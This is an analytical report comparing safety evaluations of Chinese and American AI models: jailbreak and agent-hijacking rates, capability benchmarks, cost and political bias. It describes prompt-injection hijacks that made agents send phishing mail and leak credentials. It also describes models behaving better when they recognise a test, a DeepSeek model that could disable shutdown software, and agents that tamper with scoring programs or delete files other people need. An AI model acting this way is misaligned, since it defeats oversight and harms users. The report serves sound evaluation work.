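The scores fit poorly with the idea that training R1 to reason weakened its refusals. Cisco classed two of the models it tested as reasoning models, R1 and o1-preview, and o1-preview resisted attacks best. Llama, which was not classed as a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1. A better test would have compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, to see whether the extra training had weakened V3's refusals, but Cisco did not include V3.

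DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice president, gave Wired a simpler explanation, which TweakTown quoted. He said DeepSeek had perhaps not invested in thinking about safety. This seems more plausible, and it would make the company responsible instead of the method. But Cisco had not examined DeepSeek's spending on safety. Two analysts quoted in *Transformer*, Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, also noted that DeepSeek and 16 other companies had recently signed a set of Chinese safety commitments. Signing is easy, though, and R1's scores suggest that the commitments had not yet had much effect on the model.

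Most of the articles followed Cisco in blaming DeepSeek or its low costs. Techzine's headline said the problem had nothing to do with China. BGR's *DeepSeek R1 Can Generate More Harmful Content Than Other AI, Study Finds* went furthest in blaming China, concluding from Enkrypt AI's test of one model that "Chinese AI is more likely to generate harmful content" and is therefore more dangerous. Dyos's headline called DeepSeek a "Chinese AI startup", which identifies the company without necessarily blaming the country.

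The best argument for blaming China was the contrast between DeepSeek's political censorship and its weak safeguards against harmful material. Gizmodo thought it fair to criticize DeepSeek for training its chatbot to dodge questions about Tiananmen Square but not to withhold harmful material. Clark similarly told Congress in June that the main sign of intervention in DeepSeek's systems was their conformity to party doctrine. A company under political pressure could reasonably be expected to work on politics first, but Llama did about as badly, and Meta was under no such pressure from Beijing.

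On 3 February, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reported that further training could easily remove the safeguards of R1 and of three American models that customers could adapt: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

### Commercial interests and haste

Nearly all of these testers sold AI security products or services. In its post, Cisco recommends that companies buy third-party guardrails and mentions that its test used a method similar to the one in its AI Defense product. Enkrypt AI's report ends with a checklist of continuous testing, guardrails and monitoring, which are roughly the services Enkrypt AI offers. AppSOC, another security company, published its own test of R1, which HotHardware covered under the headline *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws*. Adversa AI's chief executive, Alex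 Polyakov, told Wired that anyone not continuously attacking their own AI to find its flaws was "already compromised".

However, a company that sells guardrails benefits when any model looks weak, including an American one. Polyakov called DeepSeek "just another example of how every model can be broken", and Cisco published Llama's score in the same chart as R1's. Commercial interest explains the security companies' alarm better than it explains their focus on a Chinese model. They probably chose DeepSeek because it was getting so much attention.

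Anthropic, by contrast, competes directly with DeepSeek and supplies models to American intelligence agencies. Those interests are a reason to want its full results, but not to assume the results were wrong. R1's weights were public, so anyone who doubted the claims could test the model.

Haste weakened Cisco's report more than self-interest did. Cisco published it 11 days after R1's release, without confidence intervals or a discussion of limitations, and didn't say how many attempts its program made on each request. One reader commented on the post to ask for the procedure, to try to reproduce the results. Cisco put the cost of the whole assessment at less than $50, so running all 400 requests would have cost about $400. A few more days would have been enough to do this and settle whether R1 really was worse than Llama. If the rates had stayed the same, Llama would have resisted 16 attacks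 and R1 none, a difference that luck could not plausibly explain.

Cisco has since tested American models more thoroughly. In 2026 it tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and attack success rates ranged from 8% to 88%, according to The Next Web. In its report on closed models, Cisco (2026) concluded that none was safe enough to rule out harm from a persistent attacker. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Cisco also asked developers to document how settings such as temperature and the level of guardrails affect safety. In January 2025 Cisco had tested each model at a single temperature.

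Later testing has supported the early finding about DeepSeek itself. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind *Illusory Safety*, attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the models that CAISI evaluated in 2026. Pelrine's *Security Stress Test* reported that the attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

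## What have US government evaluations of Chinese models found?

The US government published its first evaluation of Chinese models eight months after DeepSeek released R1. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. President Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July, directed CAISI to study advanced Chinese models and publish its evaluations. According to NIST, CAISI is also supposed to assess the state of international competition in AI, how widely people are adopting foreign systems, and whether "adversaries'" systems have security flaws or spread foreign influence. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed "rapid-fire" evaluation of Chinese models as a separate line of CAISI's work.

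By early December 2026 CAISI had published at least six evaluations of Chinese models. The first five, listed in the table below, found the Chinese models less capable overall than the best American ones. Only two of the five covered both jailbreaks and agent hijacking. DeepSeek's models did badly on these tests in September 2025, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did fairly well in July 2026.

| Chinese models evaluated | Published | Capability | Refusals and jailbreaks | Agent hijacking | Narratives |
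|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Hacking only | Noted during the hacking tests | No | No |

### The DeepSeek study

CAISI compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some of the 19 were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

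The hijacking result is probably the most useful one for a business. According to NIST, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. NIST's announcement doesn't give the two rates behind the ratio, which a company would want to know before letting an agent read its email. The American average can't have been above about 8%, since no rate can exceed 100%, but a twelvefold difference could still mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

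The announcement does give jailbreak rates, 94% for R1-0528 and 8% for the American reference models, but not the number of requests or a margin of error. CAISI itself warned in a later publication on statistics that common ways of reporting benchmark results can fail to quantify uncertainty. The missing figures hardly matter here, because chance could not plausibly produce such a wide gap even with only 20 requests on each side. The comparison was also generous to DeepSeek, because R1-0528 was its most resistant model.

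The study confirmed what private testers had found earlier in the year, that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak. It also made American models look much stronger than Cisco's test had, partly because the American models CAISI tested all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI did not test Meta's Llama, which had resisted two of Cisco's 50 attacks.

In the narrative test, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points as the American models did. Because the test counts echoed talking points, a model that refused to discuss Tiananmen Square at all would presumably score well, even though most people would call that refusal censorship.

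CAISI also found that one of the American models cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. NIST said DeepSeek lagged in adoption, among other areas, but warned that downloads of its models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January.

### Lutnick's claim and the scores

Lutnick's statement about the study began with capability. "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," the secretary said. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking two months later, it published a table of scores that covers most of the models in the DeepSeek study. These are percentages of tasks solved:

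| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
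| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

GPT-5, the best closed American model in the study, dominated DeepSeek V3.1, mainly at hacking. It scored higher on all eight benchmarks, by about 29 and 34 points on the two for hacking but by less than a point on MMLU-Pro. However, Opus 4 scored lower than V3.1 on three of the eight, and OpenAI's gpt-oss scored lower on six. Gpt-oss was the only American model in the study that anyone could download, as they can V3.1, so a developer who wanted an open-weight model had good reason to prefer V3.1 for everything but hacking.

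Lutnick also said that DeepSeek's weakness "isn't just technical" and that it showed the danger of relying on foreign AI. The hijacking result supports a warning against running agents on these DeepSeek models, but the capability scores don't, because a model that solves fewer hacking tasks is less useful to criminals as well as to buyers.

### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation on 12 December. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi's scores were slightly better than this judgment implies. It solved 50.5% of CVE-Bench, compared with 36.7% for V3.1, though the two tied on Cybench. It also had the highest score of the models compared on one of the mathematics tests. It remained behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 at hacking and software engineering,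 although by then both were older models.

CAISI ran the narrative test in four languages. In Chinese, Kimi aligned with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, much the same as R1-0528. Its score was far lower in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. Americans who used Kimi only in English would therefore have met few of the talking points, while those who used it in Chinese might have met quite a lot.

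These scores cannot show whether Chinese models had become more or less slanted since September, because CAISI had expanded both the set of questions and the list of talking points. CAISI warned readers not to compare them directly with the September scores.

The evaluation reported nothing about jailbreaks or hijacking, so it doesn't show whether Kimi K2 Thinking was safer than DeepSeek's models in those respects. It did report that few people were using the model. Kimi's first-month downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were a tenth of R1's and less than a twentieth of gpt-oss's.

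### How test scores become "months behind"

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI derives such figures from test scores in several steps.

The first step borrows from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

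p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties by using a program to find the values that best fit a table of which models solved which tasks. For V4 Pro, the table covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

This method has two advantages over averaging the percentages. It adjusts for the difficulty of the tasks each model attempted, so models don't all have to take the same tests. (CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on one hacking benchmark from a subset of the tasks.) It also works with odds, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. That is sensible, since the first rise halves the number of failures and the second cuts it by a tenth.

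CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task:

| Model | Rating | Chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 93% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 43% |

The ratings come from CAISI, and the last column is calculated from them. For example, GPT-5.5 is rated 460 points above V4 Pro, and 10^(460/400) is about 14, so GPT-5.5 has odds of about 14 to 1 of succeeding at a task where V4 Pro has even odds. The margins of error are wide enough that V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini may be equally capable.

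Finally, CAISI plots each model's rating against its release date and selects the models that beat every earlier model from the same country. It fits one straight line to the selected American models and another to the selected Chinese models. The lead in months is the horizontal distance between the lines, which is how much earlier the American line reached a given rating. A simpler comparison gives the same result for V4 Pro, which performed about as well as GPT-5, a model OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

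If GPT-5 rated about 800, like V4 Pro, the American frontier rose by about 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, or about 33 points a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin of error in V4 Pro's rating equals a little under a month of progress.

The choice of benchmarks matters far more. By DeepSeek's results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap came partly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two whose tasks were not public. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance. That makes its figure more believable than DeepSeek's, since a developer can choose tests on which its model does well, and may have trained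 the model on similar material.

The method also gives each model a single ability score, so the overall lag doesn't show how the gap varies by subject. V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6 on the science and mathematics benchmarks, but it was 14 points behind on the hacking benchmark and 17 behind on a test of abstract reasoning. A policymaker worried about cyberattacks would learn more from the hacking scores than from the overall lag.

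"Eight months behind" describes how long ago American companies released a model as good as V4 Pro. It is not a forecast, and DeepSeek might need more or less than eight months to match GPT-5.5, depending on how quickly it improves. The comparison also excludes unreleased models.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro covered only capability and cost, not safeguards, which FAR.AI's attacks on the same model defeated almost every time. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In the 2025 study, the American model was cheaper. CAISI was evidently willing to publish results that did not fit Lutnick's account of American dominance.

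### GLM-5.2

In July 2026 CAISI evaluated safety again, this time testing GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model from any country at its release. Overall, it was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and at hacking it was similar to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI, using its own tests, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models in 2025.

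The two-month difference from V4 Pro's eight-month lag does not prove that China caught up between May and July. CAISI had slightly changed its set of benchmarks, and "similar to GPT-5.2" only matches the model to the nearest American release, so the estimated lag could easily be off by a month or two. UK AISI's figures are better evidence that the gap in hacking was narrowing, though they cover open-weight models in general.

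Even so, GLM-5.2 was well short of the best American models at hacking. On ExploitBench, where a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, it scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI disagreed because the model scored 41.7% on PortBench, significantly below even the older Opus 4.6.

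GLM-5.2's safety results were better than DeepSeek's. The public hijacking attacks never worked on GLM-5.2, although CAISI chose them much as a competent attacker would. For each of four malicious tasks and each hiding place (email, calendar event or document), CAISI tried all 31 attacks on practice cases and then used the most effective one on new cases.

Public attacks are also the easiest for a developer to train a model to resist, so a perfect score might show only that Z.ai had prepared for them. To address this, CAISI ran a second test in which a program invented new attacks for each model and kept refining them. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI ran this test on only one malicious task and one hiding place, five times, and concluded that GLM-5.2 was "potentially" more robust than other Chinese open-weight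 models.

GLM-5.2's refusals of openly malicious hacking requests also mostly held up when CAISI applied whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. R1-0528, less than a year earlier, had done much worse. GLM-5.2's results show that a Chinese developer could release an open-weight model with reasonable resistance to public jailbreaks. Z.ai and DeepSeek are different companies, however, so the comparison doesn't show that Chinese models in general had improved.

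GLM-5.2's safeguards were weak in biology and exploit-building. The model never refused to continue building an exploit, even with up to 300 turns for each task. CAISI suggests that the safeguards depend on openly malicious wording, so they offer little protection against an attacker who doesn't state a criminal purpose. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models and in more detail. That is harder to excuse than its help with exploits, which Z.ai might defend as a service to security teams.

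### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The next evaluation, in late July, was narrower. CAISI and UK AISI published it a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and before the planned release of the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of hacking tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. (CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, released six days earlier, had given 21.4% for the same model on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points between reports may mean little.)

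Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models achieved it in about 20. In the simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2.

Despite those averages, Kimi K3 completed the entire network attack in one of ten attempts. The two best American models had done so in six and seven. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some respects, since nobody was defending the network and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

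Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. CAISI published an assessment of the model's hacking capabilities on 17 September and described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. As of early December, this was the most recent evaluation of a Chinese model on NIST's list of CAISI publications.

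In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an independent analysis from the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The most detailed claims about GLM-5.3's safeguards come from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple attacks got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. They concluded that Z.ai had released the model without "meaningful safeguards", although they acknowledged that its abilities would also help defenders. Their verdict was much harsher than CAISI's on GLM-5.2, but the two teams tested different models with different attacks, so Z.ai's safeguards may not have become worse between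 June and August.

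## Do these tests compare like with like?

Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called CAISI's September 2025 evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford objected that CAISI had left out comparable models, kept benchmarks secret, ignored American bias and blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app and its downloadable weights. Hartford, who makes "uncensored" open models such as Dolphin, has a stake in the matter. Some of the objections are still right, and a few apply better to CAISI's later evaluations than to the one Hartford criticised.

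### Whose servers, and whose filters

CAISI accessed the Chinese and American models differently. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, it downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own cloud servers without adding filters. It used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, with their usual filters on for the refusal and hijacking tests. CAISI warned that testing the Chinese models through their companies' own services might give different results, especially on safeguards. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI also ran DeepSeek's weights itself in 2025.

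Whether the comparison is unfair depends on the question. It matches the choice facing a company that could either host GLM-5.2 itself or rent Opus 4.8. Testing bare weights also makes sense for someone worried about criminals, who can download them too. But the comparison can't show that Z.ai trained its model less carefully than Anthropic did. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models, and some of that gap may come from filters that blocked answers the American models would otherwise have given.

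CAISI could have separated the two explanations. Its capability tests used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards. Asking those versions the biology questions as well would have shown how much of the gap came from training. Testing GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service would have shown what Z.ai's customers get.

The hosting objection is a weak defense of DeepSeek. Pelrine reports that FAR.AI attacked V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official service and that nearly every attack succeeded, so any filters DeepSeek runs there made little difference.

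OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the American models in the 2025 study, also helps to answer the objection because its weights are open. NIST reports that the American models used for comparison together complied with 8% of requests in the jailbreak test, against 94% for R1-0528. If CAISI averaged the results of four American models and gpt-oss was one of them, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything, which would leave a gap of at least 62 points between two open-weight models. However, NIST's announcement doesn't list the American models it includes in the jailbreak figure, and Hartford calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but gives no figure.

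Hartford's own complaint about hosting concerned privacy. DeepSeek's app sends a user's prompts to China, the weights send nothing when someone runs them locally, and a third-party host has its own rules. Hartford accuses NIST of deliberately confusing these three cases. The distinction is sound, and NIST doesn't draw it when reporting a surge in downloads alongside warnings about national security. But NIST doesn't allege in the announcement that the weights contain spyware or a backdoor, a claim that Hartford spends much of the essay rebutting.

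Hartford also invites readers to run DeepSeek on their own machines and confirm that no data leaves. That is a good test for a chatbot, but an attacker who hijacks an agent with access to email can make it send data out no matter where the weights are running. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents gave away login credentials.

### The choice of American models

CAISI compared DeepSeek with gpt-oss, so Hartford is wrong to say that it included no other open models. Hartford also asks, "Where's Llama? Mistral? Falcon?" The absence of Llama is a fair complaint, since Cisco had found it about as easy to jailbreak as R1.

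Hartford also wanted a comparison with early American models such as GPT-3, from 2020, but nobody choosing a model in 2025 was considering it. It would be more reasonable to compare a young company's first reasoning model with an American company's first reasoning model. DeepSeek does badly on that comparison too, since R1 resisted none of Cisco's 50 attacks, while OpenAI's o1-preview, released four months earlier, resisted 37.

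A competition run by the AI security start-up Gray Swan shows how much the choice of reference model can matter. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe how 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The organisers hid the models' names from the attackers. Some of the results:

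| Model | Developer | Country | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | US | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | US | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | US | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | China | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | US | 8.5% |

The best and worst of the 13 models were both American. One could truthfully report from this table that a leading Chinese model was nearly ten times as easy to hijack as an American one, or that a leading American model was nearly twice as easy to hijack as a Chinese one.

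The second comparison is a little unfair to Google. Gemini did worst in tasks where the agent operates a computer through screenshots, with an attack success rate of 16.2%, and Kimi couldn't attempt those because it doesn't process images. Without them, Gemini would still have ranked last, but by less. The order changed when the researchers replayed a selection of successful attacks on every model. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL then did worst, at 53%, followed by Amazon's Nova 1 Premier at 51%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 45%, Kimi K2 Thinking at 30% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.5%.

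In the competition, the Claude and GPT models were clearly harder to hijack than most others. The American models in CAISI's DeepSeek study all came from the developers of Claude and GPT, Anthropic and OpenAI. Its twelvefold hijacking ratio therefore compares DeepSeek with the American companies whose models best resist hijacking, and it may not hold for a business that uses Google's or Amazon's models.

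CAISI staff were among the paper's authors. CAISI wrote in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that the models "differed sharply", but did not name the best or the worst. But it reminded readers that DeepSeek's models had been more vulnerable than leading American ones.

The cost comparisons depend even more on the reference model. In 2025 CAISI found that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar results, Axios reported. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, cited the testing firm Artificial Analysis as saying that DeepSeek had just released newer versions and cut its prices by more than half. CAISI had not tested those versions. If the new versions used as many tokens (the fragments of text by which companies bill) as V3.1, a 50% price cut would have made DeepSeek about 23% cheaper than GPT-5 mini instead of 54% more expensive.

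Hartford complained that NIST gave no method for its cost claim. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 2026, it did explain how it chose an American model for the cost comparison. It excluded models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This rule selects the American model with the best chance of beating DeepSeek on price, but V4 Pro was still cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

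Even then, which model is cheaper depends on the job. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while OpenAI charged $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. If both models use the same number of tokens and no input gets the discount for repeated text, V4 Pro is cheaper only when the output is about as long as the input or longer. Someone who summarises long documents would probably pay less for GPT-5.4 mini.

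### Private benchmarks

Some of CAISI's benchmarks are private, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. Hartford calls this "advocacy research". But developers can train on the questions in public benchmarks, and agents can look up the answers. When CAISI read through transcripts of Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a task by using a solution from the internet, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. It found none for DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528. The public benchmark slightly favored the American models here, and a private one would have been fairer to DeepSeek.

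Secrecy matters at least as much for refusal tests. CAISI's hacking set has only 30 requests, and a developer who obtained the list could train a model to refuse those 30 and little else.

Because the safety requests are secret, outsiders have to trust the tester. There are so few requests that a biased selection could change the result without anyone outside knowing. CAISI has taken some steps to show that it runs the Chinese models properly. Before reporting its own results for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, it reproduced scores that the developers had published. On the mathematics tests it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. These steps are good evidence that CAISI treated the models fairly in the capability tests, but not that the private safety questions were well chosen.

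Similar findings from other testers are a better check, and many have found DeepSeek's safeguards weak. Even a Chinese safety group found problems in DeepSeek's latest model in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The group reported that the model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

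V4 Pro also lagged in capability outside the private tests, scoring 14 points below Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive, a hacking benchmark that CAISI has made public. The evidence for the finding about GLM-5.2 and biology is weaker, because it comes from a private set of questions and CAISI doesn't say how many there were.

As a compromise between secrecy and openness, Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software and 95 of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen, and gave the full data to CAISI and UK AISI. They also gave partner companies the attacks on those companies' own models and on open-weight models. The partners they name are OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. These companies can now train their models to resist the attacks, while Chinese developers have only the published ones. If American models do better in a later comparison, this head start could be part of the reason.

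The charge of advocacy applies more to Lutnick's statement about the DeepSeek study than to CAISI's work as a whole. The agency's later evaluations were sometimes favourable to Chinese models, and it has also published hijacking tests of an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Bias towards Beijing, and towards Washington

Hartford's complaint about political bias, that CAISI "didn't test U.S. models for U.S. bias", is largely right. CAISI did run its narrative test on American models, but only to detect Chinese Communist Party positions. The 2025 version had 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. A model that repeated the U.S. government's position on every question would have got an excellent score.

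Guey, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, built a test that can detect bias toward either the United States or China. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), they asked five Chinese models, five American ones and France's Mistral about seven disputes, including Taiwan, Xinjiang and trade. They later updated the study with 2026 models.

The researchers' main difficulty was that some models agree with almost anything, so they wrote each statement in two opposite forms. For example, one form was that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the other was the reverse. They scored each answer from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US). If a model agrees with both forms, its scores of +1 and −1 average to zero, whereas a model with a consistent position gets two similar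 scores that don't cancel out. With two languages and 64 repetitions, this came to 19,712 answers.

All five Chinese models leaned towards China, averaging −0.75. DeepSeek leaned furthest, at −1.19, and GLM least, at −0.35. The American models averaged +0.12 and ranged from −0.28 for Gemini to +0.52 for GPT-4o mini. After a correction for running 11 tests, only four models, all Chinese, had a lean statistically distinguishable from zero.

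This result, from a Chinese university, supports CAISI's finding that Chinese models are more slanted towards Beijing. But the American models took sides on particular issues, and these leanings roughly cancelled out in their average. They scored +0.82 on Taiwan, +0.87 on technology and −1.02 on the dominance of the dollar. CAISI's test would not have found the pro-American answers on Taiwan.

Language mattered about as much as the developer's country. All 11 models, including the American ones, moved towards China when Guey and colleagues asked in Mandarin, by 0.84 points on average. Portuguese moved them by only 0.12, so the shift is mostly specific to Mandarin. If it were the same size for both groups, American models would average about −0.30 in Mandarin and Chinese models about −0.33 in English, which is nearly the same. CAISI likewise found Kimi K2 Thinking far more aligned with party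 positions in Chinese than in English. The text available in each language is a more likely cause than censorship law, which can explain why Chinese developers' models lean towards Beijing but can't easily explain why Claude leans further that way in Mandarin.

The study tested only one model from each developer except OpenAI, which had two, so it can't separate a country's influence from a company's. Its questions also concern matters of opinion, whereas CAISI counts statements it considers inaccurate or misleading. A score of zero on the Tsinghua scale means balance between two governments, not accuracy.

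Neither test measures whether a model is dangerous, and the ranking can change when a government includes political content in its definition of safety. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models for use in Chinese education, and the Chinese general-purpose models took the top places on safety. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 86.1, Claude Opus 4.8 78.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 70.2. The American models refused 40–50% of the requests that the researchers thought a model should refuse, while three of the four Chinese general-purpose models refused at least 94.7%.

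Part of the explanation is that some of those requests concerned material sensitive specifically in China. The gap between the two groups was 28.9 points wider on these than on requests that would be harmful anywhere. However, the Chinese models also refused more of the universally harmful requests. Most of the *ELBench* requests were made directly, and a model can refuse nearly all direct requests but still comply when jailbroken, as V4 Pro evidently does. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the American findings about DeepSeek.

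### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It can distort a comparison if some models recognise tests more often than others and behave better when they do. Suppose two models each comply with half of the malicious requests they get from real users, but refuse any they recognise as a test. If one recognises 80% of the test requests and the other recognises 20%, they will comply with 10% and 40% of them respectively. The first will look four times as safe, although both behave the same with real users.

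Test awareness can't explain away R1-0528's 94% compliance with jailbroken requests, because if the model behaved better when it noticed the test, its true rate is even higher. Awareness could in principle have improved the American models' scores, but to close the gap they would have to comply with almost every jailbroken request outside a test. The objection applies more strongly to GLM-5.2's perfect score against public hijacking attacks, because CAISI ran that test in a simulated office with artificial emails, and its assessment includes no measure of how often the model noticed.

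Outsiders can look for signs of evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning. They can read all of an open-weight model's reasoning, but Dziemian and colleagues note that the leading companies typically don't show users the raw reasoning. This makes it easier to catch a Chinese open-weight model behaving well because it is being tested than a closed American one. A finding that Chinese models do this would not be evidence of a difference between the countries unless American models had been examined equally closely.

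### Country, openness and developer

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the benchmark has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

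The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). All six models are American and closed:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
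| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
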